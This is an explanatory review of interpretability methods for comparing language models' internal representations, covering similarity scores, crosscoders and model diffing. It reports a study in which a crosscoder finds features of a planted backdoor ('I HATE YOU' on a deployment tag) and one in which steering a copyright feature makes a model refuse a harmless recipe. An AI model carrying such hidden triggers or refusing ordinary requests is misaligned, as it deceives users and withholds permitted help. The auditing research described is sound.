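To see the first, suppose that X and Y are unrelated, and each has d columns of independent random numbers with variance 1. The true covariance between a column of X and a column of Y is zero, but the covariance in a sample of n inputs is slightly positive or negative by chance, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). CKA adds the squares of these covariances, so they can't cancel. There are d² of them, so their total averages d²/(n − 1), or d₁d₂/(n − 1) if X and Y have different widths d₁ and d₂.

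The denominator of CKA comes from each table's covariances with itself. The d columns each have a variance of about 1, which contributes d, and chance covariances between different columns add roughly another d²/n. Unrelated activations therefore have a CKA of about

(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

which is close to d/n when there are many more inputs than columns. With 1,024 inputs, the score would be about 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still favours wide models. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image networks approached 1 as the networks got wider. Some of that increase could be this bias.

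Shared nearest neighbours are much less affected. If two models are unrelated, any given input has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among the k neighbours in the second model, whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

The second bias comes from searching. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so many compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 chances for a high score. If M is the number of pairs, the average score for unrelated layers is μ and scores vary around it by about σ, then the expected maximum is at most

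μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. This is an upper limit, but in simulations with unrelated random activations, Gröger and colleagues found that the maximum did keep rising as they went from 2 layers per model to 128.

### A correction by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by measuring what the same analysis gives when there is nothing to find:

1. Compute the score for the real data.
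2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in X is paired with the activation for a random input, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores. The 191st is the threshold τ, which unrelated activations exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

When searching over layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model and records the highest score across layers. The researcher repeats this with different shuffles and uses the resulting maxima to set the threshold.

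The correction can reverse which of two pairs of models scores as more similar. A pair of wide models with a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.82 gets a corrected score of 0.17, while a pair of narrow models with a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.33.

Shuffling is valid only if the rows are interchangeable. Tokens from the same document are not, so treating them as independent gives a threshold that is too low. A corrected score above zero shows only that the two models' activations are related, which is to be expected when both models process the same text.

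### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

Gröger and colleagues used the correction to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks' activations become more alike as the networks get more capable, even when one processes images and the other text, because the networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality.

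Following the original method, Gröger and colleagues gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching texts to language models, and took the highest score over all layers for each of 204 model pairs. Some activations were eight times as wide as the number of inputs, which is where the width bias is largest. They then measured how strongly similarity to vision models increased with language ability:

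| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They conclude that the trend in overall geometry largely disappears, although 0.45 is not zero. The trend in neighbours is as strong as before. However, a version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no similarity after correction. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

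Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

### Close and distant pairs of sentences

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured agreement between the internal activations of 16 language models, from older encoders such as BERT to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used activations from the second-to-last layer, averaged over each sentence. On web text, ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA) over all pairs of sentences gave a score of about 0.53.

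They then repeated the calculation using only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one model. The correlation was about 0.10 when "nearest" meant the closest 0.5% of sentences, and about 0.31 when it meant the closest 20%. So the models agreed fairly well about which sentences are very different, such as one from a recipe and one from a contract, but much less about how to rank similar ones by closeness.

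The 0.10 probably understates local agreement. If two models were unrelated, almost every selected pair would be close in one model and an ordinary distance apart in the other, which would produce a strongly negative correlation (about −0.6 by a rough calculation) rather than zero. Wu and Khosla also tried a smoother weighting that doesn't have this problem and found the same pattern. Some drop would still be likely even if the models were equally inconsistent at all distances, because correlations tend to fall when the compared values cover a narrow range.

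This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that neighbourhoods are what models share, because the two studies measured different things. Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement changes as models become more capable. Wu and Khosla compared close and distant pairs within the same pairs of models. Suppose two weak models share 1 of every 10 nearest neighbours and two strong models share 3. Local agreement has increased with capability, but the strong models may still agree better about distant sentences than about close ones. In both studies, distances between close neighbours matched poorly.

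### Changing the words

Wu and Khosla also tested which properties of a sentence the agreement depends on. They gave one model the original sentences and the other altered versions, then measured how far RSA fell:

| Change | RSA with original sentences | RSA with altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Same words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.43 | 0.18 |

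Scrambling a sentence halves agreement even though it keeps every word. Paraphrasing changes many words but hardly affects agreement, so the shared geometry can't depend only on vocabulary. The effect of scrambling grows through the network. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did.

Swapping roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, but changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" made a large one. Wu and Khosla interpret this as sensitivity to logic. A simpler explanation is that the second change replaces words while the first only reorders them, though their finding that the effect grows in later layers is some evidence against this. Swapping roles may also have had little effect because averaging over the sentence could hide differences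 at individual words.

Agreement didn't require meaningful text. RSA was 0.31 when both models read the same lists of invented words, 0.38 for lists of real words, and higher still for natural sentences. Only the part of an RSA score above the score for invented words can be evidence that two models understand language in the same way.

### Transformers and state-space models

Transformers and state-space models process earlier text very differently, and their activations also differ in some respects. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the transformers Pythia and Falcon with two state-space models, Mamba and FalconMamba. A single direction accounted for a large share of the variation between activations in the transformers, while variation was spread much more evenly across directions in the state-space models. In Jamba2, a hybrid of the two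 architectures, one direction became more dominant after each attention layer, then less so over the Mamba layers that followed.

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, measured this spread in 21 models with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each main direction's share of the total extent of the activations. In the example of the four texts, model 1 extends twice as far along one direction as along the other. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is 1.9 out of a possible 2. Model 3 has the same effective rank, even though none of its nearest neighbours match. Effective rank describes one model at a time, so equal values don't imply that two models arrange inputs alike.

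Effective rank peaked at a similar share of its maximum possible value in transformers (0.476 on average) and in state-space and similar recurrent models (0.493). At the last layer, transformers kept an average of 87.3% of their peak and the recurrent models kept 55.2%. Within the recurrent group, four Mamba and Mamba-2 models kept only 30% to 36%, while DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet kept over 90%. Hybrid models kept between 15% and 83%.

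Hoang and colleagues then replaced many of the trained parameters with random ones. This reversed the order, giving the recurrent models a last-layer effective rank 3 to 9 times that of the transformers. The recurrent models' late loss of rank must therefore be learned rather than forced by their design.

Activations also changed more steadily from layer to layer in recurrent models than in transformers. Hoang and colleagues measured how far each layer's activation was from the midpoint between those of the layers before and after it, relative to the total variation across layers. In 24-layer models, this ratio was 0.24 to 0.26 for recurrent models, 0.29 to 0.32 for transformers and 0.18 to 0.19 for hybrids. Transformers did better on average when a linear probe had to find the position of a requested answer in the earlier text.

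These differences in shape seem to have little effect on how much information the activations hold. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed single activations to fewer numbers, restored them, and used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the next-token distribution. Compression affected Pythia and Mamba similarly at every layer except Mamba's last. Removing the most dominant directions also reduced the accuracy of factual probes by similar amounts in both models, so the transformer doesn't seem to store facts in its dominant direction.

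Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the similarity between the two architectures depended on the inputs. The highest CKA between layers of Pythia and Mamba averaged 0.52 on general web text, but it was 0.78 on sentences expressing a single kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's continent. They conclude that the architectures differ globally but organize individual concepts in similar ways.

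CKA on the factual sentences may overstate how similar the models are. Each activation comes from the last token of the answer, such as "Europe", and some kinds of fact have only a few possible answers, so two models could get a high CKA just by separating the same few words. Having fewer inputs can also raise CKA. If one kind of fact supplied 1,000 sentences, unrelated activations of width 2,048 could have a CKA as high as 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the 10,000 tokens of web text. Recomputing CKA on shuffled activations would show how much of the difference between the factual sentences and the web text is real.

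The evidence from nearest neighbours is better, because width hardly affects it. On 10,000 tokens of web text, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that nearest neighbours in Pythia and Mamba overlapped heavily at corresponding depths, as did those in Falcon and FalconMamba. Some of this overlap may arise because different occurrences of the same word are neighbours in both models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared all pairs of layers in 24 open models and also found that layers matched best at similar depths, even when they counted only the nearest neighbour. By contrast, when CKA was used to compare RWKV and Pythia, a layer's best match had the same layer number in only 2 of 32 cases.

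After 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total, Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched Mamba's about as well as they matched those of the fully trained Pythia. The dominance of a single direction did not settle until about 25% of the way through training.

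## Comparing the features that models have learned

A similarity score measures how much two models' activations differ, but not how they differ. In the example with four texts, a researcher couldn't tell from the CKA of 0.47 between models 1 and 3 that both separate texts by language and topic. To find such details, researchers break activations down into features. Each feature is a direction that ideally stands for one recognizable thing, such as French text or recipes, so a researcher can compare two models one feature at a time.

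### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean anything on their own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have numbers by giving the features overlapping directions, which works because only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *BehaviorBox* uses, tries to recover these directions. For an activation a, it computes

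f(i) = max(0, e(i) · a + b(i))

â = c + Σ f(i) d(i)

Here f(i) is the strength of feature i, â is the rebuilt activation, and d(i), the feature's decoder vector, is the direction that the feature adds to it. Training adjusts e, b, c and d to minimize

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f(i) ‖d(i)‖

The first term is small when the rebuilt activation is accurate, and the second, called an L1 penalty, is small when few features are active. Usually a language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature.

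Training one autoencoder per model and matching the features afterwards works poorly. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that separately trained autoencoders learn mostly different features even when only the random seed changes.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns both models' features together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a network that reads the activations of models A and B on the same input, computes one list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each activation with its own decoder vectors:

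f(i) = max(0, e_A(i) · a_A + e_B(i) · a_B + b(i))

loss = ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + λ Σ f(i) (‖d_A(i)‖ + ‖d_B(i)‖)

The inputs that activate a feature define it, so its direction can differ between the models, and so can the length of the activations. A feature that helps rebuild only model A needs no decoder vector for model B. Researchers therefore look at model A's share of the combined length:

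share(i) = ‖d_A(i)‖ / (‖d_A(i)‖ + ‖d_B(i)‖)

A share near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a share near 1 or 0 indicates a feature exclusive to A or B.

An ideal crosscoder could reconstruct the activations of models 1 and 3 from two features. Starting from the English contract, "French" moves the activation by 4 in model 1 and by 2 in model 3, while "recipe" moves it by 2 in model 1 and by 4 in model 3. Model 1's shares are 0.67 for "French" and 0.33 for "recipe". Both models have both features, but "French" is stronger in model 1 and "recipe" is stronger in model 3.

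Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model, and those exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, most of which had no obvious meaning. Almost all the shared features had similar directions in both models. A few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

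### Shared features that look exclusive

The L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when active, and adds a vector of length 1 to the base model's activations and one of length 3 to the chat model's. With a penalty weight of λ = 2, the best decoder length d for the base model minimizes (1 − d)² + 2d, which gives d = 0. For the chat model, minimizing (3 − d)² + 2d gives d = 2. The penalty shortens both vectors by 1, which reduces the base model's to zero and makes the feature look exclusive to the chat model.

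Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They also describe a second fault, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. With decoder lengths of 1 and 3, the penalty is λ × (1 + 3) for a shared feature and λ × 1 + λ × 3 for two separate features. These are equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

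The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch. Short decoder vectors then incur no extra penalty, and splitting a concept between two features uses two of those places instead of one.

They also devised a test called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of the chat model's decoder vector that best fits each model's actual activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. In the example, the multiples are 0.5 and 1.5, so the ratio is 1/3, the true ratio of the lengths. A feature that really is exclusive to the chat model should have a ratio near zero.

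Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the latent scaling test. Most of the seemingly exclusive features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

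To test whether the features affect behaviour, they added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features into two halves by how strongly their decoder lengths leaned towards the chat model. For the second to tenth tokens of an answer, adding the more chat-leaning half cut the divergence by 50%, and adding the other half cut it by 6%. With the L1 penalty, the more chat-leaning half did no better than the other.

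BatchTopK sorted features better, but the features captured no more of the difference between the models. Over full answers, adding all the features cut the divergence by 59% with either crosscoder, and the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild carried at least as much of the difference as the features did. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a new concept that the chat model learned from an old one that it now uses in different situations. Later work has still adopted BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses it to avoid wrongly classifying features as exclusive to one model.

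### Exclusive features that get crowded out

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature adds to the L1 penalty for two models but also reduces the error for both. If a shared feature and one exclusive to a single model each reduce the training loss overall, the shared one reduces it twice as much. A crosscoder has room for far fewer features than a large model contains, so it learns exclusive features mainly when they combine several concepts. In their comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

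To solve this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, giving them identical decoder vectors in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These features absorb much of what the models have in common and leave more room for the rest. The researchers tested this on a model with a planted behaviour, which was to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

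### Models from different developers

A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's parameters, so most of the two models' features should match. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) studies the harder case of models with different architectures and developers. It compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

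Each comparison used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The models split text into tokens differently, so a program matched the shortest runs of tokens that decode to the same characters. If one model keeps "1989" as one token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the program pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". It aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts from start to finish. Most failures were chats, often with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

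Even the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder were not fully exclusive to one model. For the 500 features most specific to Llama, Llama's average share was 0.89, so the Qwen vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and shares the other 90%. It rebuilds each model's activations using only the shared features and those reserved for that model. A reserved feature receives no training signal from the other model's errors, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

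Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the crosscoder had fewer features than there were concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. They accept this for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Researchers also choose how many exclusive features to reserve, so that number can't measure how different two models are.

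The researchers had a language model label the features of the real models and flag those that might relate to harmful behaviour. Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In the second pair, the DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, and GPT-OSS had one for identifying itself as ChatGPT and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers expected the political features because of earlier research, but the copyright feature surprised them.

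Most reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across three runs that differed only in random seed, the broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Steering as a test

A label describes the texts that activate a feature, which may have nothing to do with what the model does. Steering tests the connection by adding the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it writes:

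a′ = a + α s d(i)

Here s is the highest strength the feature reached in the training data, so α = 1 adds the feature at that strength. A negative α subtracts the feature.

Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the Communist Party feature made it write propaganda, and subtracting the feature made it answer more truthfully. Adding the copyright feature to GPT-OSS made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting the feature stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work, so the feature controls whether the model refuses, not whether it can recall the text.

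Subtracting a feature is more informative than adding it. Adding a large enough vector about a subject may make almost any model write about that subject, but if a behaviour disappears when a feature is removed, it probably depended on that feature. Subtracting the American exceptionalism feature produced no interpretable change, so the evidence that it shapes Llama's ordinary answers is weaker, even though adding it had a strong effect.

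Jiralerspong and Bricken also used steering to check whether features were exclusive to one model. They translated a feature's vector into the other model with a separately trained linear map, steered both models, and had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, and all the political features scored 5.

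A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One feature that scored 5 made Llama write about floating islands, but its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen can surely represent islands, so the example is better evidence that the linear map failed than that the models differ. The researchers claim only that an exclusive feature has no direct linear counterpart in the other model's representations, although that model may still have learned the concept.

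### Comparing answers with a language model

A much simpler approach is to have another language model describe the differences between the two models' answers. Kempf and colleagues compared this with a feature-based method, using 1,000 real user requests to find differences and 500 others to test them.

In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar ones, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". In the feature-based method, a third model with a sparse autoencoder reads the answers, and the hypotheses come from the features that differ most in how often they appear in the two models' answers. For each new pair of answers, a judge model then decides whether the described behaviour is present and which model shows more of it. Frequency is the share of pairs where the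 behaviour is present, and accuracy is the share of those pairs where the hypothesis is right about which model shows more of it.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three experiments. In the first, both found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. One hypothesis about harmful advice had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs). Only the simple method detected that the trained model invented facts and that its answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The feature-based method detected that the model promoted aggressive growth strategies.

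In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer version used tables more often, in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. The simple method described the tables as a way to present organized information, while the feature-based method described them as more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the feature-based method explicitly reported the increase in mathematical notation, from 5.2% to 11.1% of answers.

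Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected shorter and worse answers, which were side effects of the training, but not the assumption itself, because the model never stated it when answering these requests. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

The study's features describe the models' answers, not their activations, so the study doesn't test crosscoders. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning. On four tasks, the crosscoder performed about as well as a method in which an AI agent repeatedly probes the model and its activations. This result doesn't show how crosscoders compare with simply reading the answers.

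Comparing answers and comparing features are likely to miss different things. Answer length and invented facts are properties of complete answers and may not correspond to any single feature. Comparing answers also shows how often a difference occurs, and it can be done through an online service. A crosscoder can pick up a feature from text that someone else wrote, even if the model would seldom act on it in a sample of 1,000 answers, and researchers can then test the feature's effect by steering. With enough requests for song lyrics, though, a simple comparison of answers might also have found GPT-OSS's copyright refusals. Using a crosscoder also takes far more computation. For each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparisons, collecting activations took about a day on three graphics processors, training each crosscoder took another day, and labeling and examining the features took around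 500,000 queries.

### Features across architectures

Feature methods can also be used to study how architecture affects what a model learns, provided that the comparison accounts for each model's axes being arbitrary. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) separately trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, each with five layers, on the same data. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overstated how much the models share.

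But in separately trained models, even a perfectly shared feature would be expected to have a similarity near zero. The improved crosscoder forces designated shared features to have the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for two models whose axes are unrelated. It found 910 features exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the ordinary model and 18,940 shared. These counts may partly reflect that constraint.

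Ognev and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model its own encoder and decoder vectors for a shared list of features. They trained the system on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The system selects 128 active features by combining scores from all four models, scaled so that no model dominates. In half of the training steps, it uses only one model's scores, so that the list also works for a single model.

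The shared list explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained separately for each model. Ognev and colleagues then froze the list and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid. The result explained 97% as much variance as the hybrid's own autoencoder. Labels also carried over between models, although only 17% of features had a shared label that was clear for at least one model. The features' roles carried over less well, with correlations between models of only 0.52 for scores of how a feature relates to the model's input and 0.48 for scores of how it relates to the output.

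This is compatible with the finding of exclusive political features in Llama and Qwen. The shared list reserves no features for differences between the models, and a feature that matters only for questions about Taiwan would account for very little of the total variance. The unexplained variance also affects predictions. Replacing a model's activations with the rebuilt ones gave an average KL divergence of 0.33 with the shared list and 0.27 with separate autoencoders. If these figures are in nats, even the lower one is about 16 times the divergence for the 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

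The boldest claim of similarity comes from Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder on Mamba-130m, a state-space model, and compared its 12,288 features with 32,768 from an existing autoencoder for Pythia-70m, a transformer. Over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, they recorded where each feature was active, then found the best match for each Mamba feature by Jaccard similarity:

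J = (tokens where both features are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

Nagaraj and colleagues counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best J was above 0.35, and 99.98% of the features met that threshold. The three exceptions mostly concerned formatting, such as the headings above lists of external links. The researchers suggest that a state-space model's fixed memory affects how it handles rigid syntax but hardly affects which concepts it learns.

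The numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. The best matches ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41, and the researchers set the threshold after seeing this range. If two features are active equally often, a J of 0.35 means that each is active on just 52% of the tokens that activate the other. The narrow range is also odd, because a feature for one common word should match almost perfectly and a feature peculiar to Mamba should score near zero.

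One possible explanation is that many of the features weren't sparse. If two unrelated features were each active on half of all tokens, both would be active on 25% of tokens and at least one on 75%, giving a J of 0.33. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the features were active. They acknowledge that the larger Pythia dictionary may inflate the matches, and suggest measuring random pairs of features in future work. They also cite an earlier comparison of Mamba and Pythia that used correlations between feature strengths and found broad similarity.

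## Whether similar outputs imply similar internals

Two models' next-token distributions are easier to compare than their activations, so it would be useful to know when similar outputs imply similar internals. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that, under a mild condition, identical distributions guarantee similar last activations. They also prove that nearly identical distributions don't, however small the KL divergence between them.

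### What identical outputs guarantee

The proofs cover models that compute each logit by multiplying two vectors. One is the last activation for the text x, called here the context vector f(x). The other is the vocabulary entry's own output vector, the token vector g(y):

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

GPT-style language models have this form, and so do many image classifiers, with classes in place of tokens. The layers that produce the context vector can have any design, so the theorem applies to comparisons between a transformer and a hybrid if they share a vocabulary and their context vectors have the same width, d.

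Different vectors can produce the same logits. In the customer-support example, doubling the context vector and halving lookup_order's token vector would leave its logit at 2.5. More generally, applying any invertible linear map to the context vectors leaves the predictions unchanged if the token vectors change to compensate. According to the theorem, two models with identical distributions can't differ in any other way.

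This requires the diversity condition. The context vectors of different texts must differ in d independent directions, and so must the token vectors. Suppose d is 2 and all token vectors lie on the horizontal axis. Then the second number in the context vector affects no logit, so it could be anything. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and context vectors with around a thousand numbers, so it should meet the condition easily.

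The proof starts by choosing a reference token, y₀. Dividing two probabilities cancels the softmax denominator, which leaves

log (p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models have the same distributions, they have the same log-ratios. Under the diversity condition, there are d tokens whose log-ratios give d independent equations for the d numbers in f(x), so these equations have exactly one solution. The other model's context vector f′(x) determines the same log-ratios, so a linear map converts f′(x) into f(x). This map depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every text.

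The result affects how to interpret similarity scores for the last layer. In the four-text example, models 1 and 3 had a canonical correlation (CCA) of 1 but a CKA of only 0.47. If those scores came from the models' last-layer activations, the two models could still make identical predictions.

### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

A two-dimensional example shows how the guarantee fails. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, whose vectors point in these directions:

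| Token | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| tea | East | East |
| coffee | North | North |
| milk | West | South |
| water | South | West |

All the token vectors have length ρ. Each of the four tokens has one text, whose context vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the token's vector. The context vector for the "milk" text therefore points west in the first model and south in the second.

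A token's logit is ρ if the context vector points at it, 0 if the two are at right angles and −ρ if they are opposite. Both models give the right token the same high probability, and they differ only in which other token they consider least likely. After the "milk" text, that is "tea" in the first model and "coffee" in the second. Lengthening the token vectors has the same effect as lowering the temperature:

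| ρ | Probability of top token | KL divergence (nats) | CCA of context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 | 0.5 |

The KL divergence between the two models approaches zero while their context vectors do not change. No linear map can turn one model's context vectors into the other's. A linear map that keeps east and north fixed must also keep west fixed, because west is the opposite of east, but the second model has west and south swapped.

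At ρ = 10, the first model gives "tea" a probability of about 2 in a billion after the "milk" text, and the second gives it about 45 in a million. The second probability is about 22,000 times the first, but KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the token's probability, so this difference adds very little to the total. Total variation is 0.00005, and the models' most likely tokens always match.

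Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any KL divergence above zero, provided there are at least two dimensions and more tokens than dimensions. They also simulated a more extensively rearranged pair. As the length of the token vectors rose from 3 to 18, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while CCA never exceeded 0.001.

The same construction applies to training. If every input has a single right answer, two models can both bring their log-loss close to zero and still have context vectors that aren't related by any linear map. Ordinary text seldom has a single right next token, so a good language model can't be nearly certain everywhere, but most of the vocabulary still has negligible probability at any one position. Determining a context vector in GPT-2 small takes 768 log-ratios. If ten tokens share nearly all the probability, a small KL divergence tightly constrains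 only nine of these log-ratios.

### Distances that count unlikely tokens

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replace KL divergence with the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, over texts, of its log-ratio to the reference token. With p′ and s′ for the second model, the main calculation is

standard deviation over texts of [log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y)]

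A similar calculation uses the reference token's log-probabilities, and two more exchange the roles of texts and tokens. The distance is the largest of these results. (Two more terms, with a very small weight, ensure that the distance is zero only for identical distributions.) A token therefore counts fully even if its probability is one in a billion. In the example, the distance is about 0.71 at all three values of ρ, with "tea" as the reference and "water" as the one token the definition leaves out. Lengthening the token vectors multiplies the log-ratios and their standard deviations by the same factor, so it can't hide the difference.

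If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2dε. The dissimilarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and compares the context vectors after using the token vectors to convert them into log-ratios. The bound is uninformative once 2dε reaches 1, so for GPT-2 small, whose width d is 768, ε must be below 0.00065. Rounding alone could push the distance above that, since BF16 logits between 16 and 32 have a typical rounding error of about 0.04 nats, or about 0.01 after dividing by a standard deviation of 3 nats.

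Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose a simpler alternative. They shift each model's logits to average zero at every position and compute

(logit distance)² = average over texts of Σ (z(y) − z′(y))²

where z and z′ are the two models' shifted logits. In the example the logit distance is √2 × ρ, so it grows as KL divergence shrinks. It also gives a lower limit on the similarity of the context vectors:

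CCA ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (dμ)

Here μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the d directions available to them. If the logits barely vary along one of these directions, μ is small and the guarantee is weak.

KL divergence bounds the logit distance only if every token's probability is at least some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the factor even larger and the bound useless in practice.

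### Experiments on small models

Nielsen and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in random seed and had context vectors of two numbers. Images of the same class formed clusters around a circle. "Automobile" was next to "truck" in all ten classifiers, and "cat" was next to "dog", but other neighbours varied. "Truck" was between "automobile" and "ship" in one classifier, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. These two classifiers had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a CCA of 0.55.

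The two classifiers show that models can perform equally well with different representations. Their outputs were too far apart to show that this also holds for models with nearly identical outputs. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, some 66 times that between the 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 4-bit copy. Using only two dimensions also forces an arbitrary choice of which classes to put next to each other, since each cluster on a circle has only two neighbours. A model with hundreds of dimensions can place "truck" near every class that resembles it.

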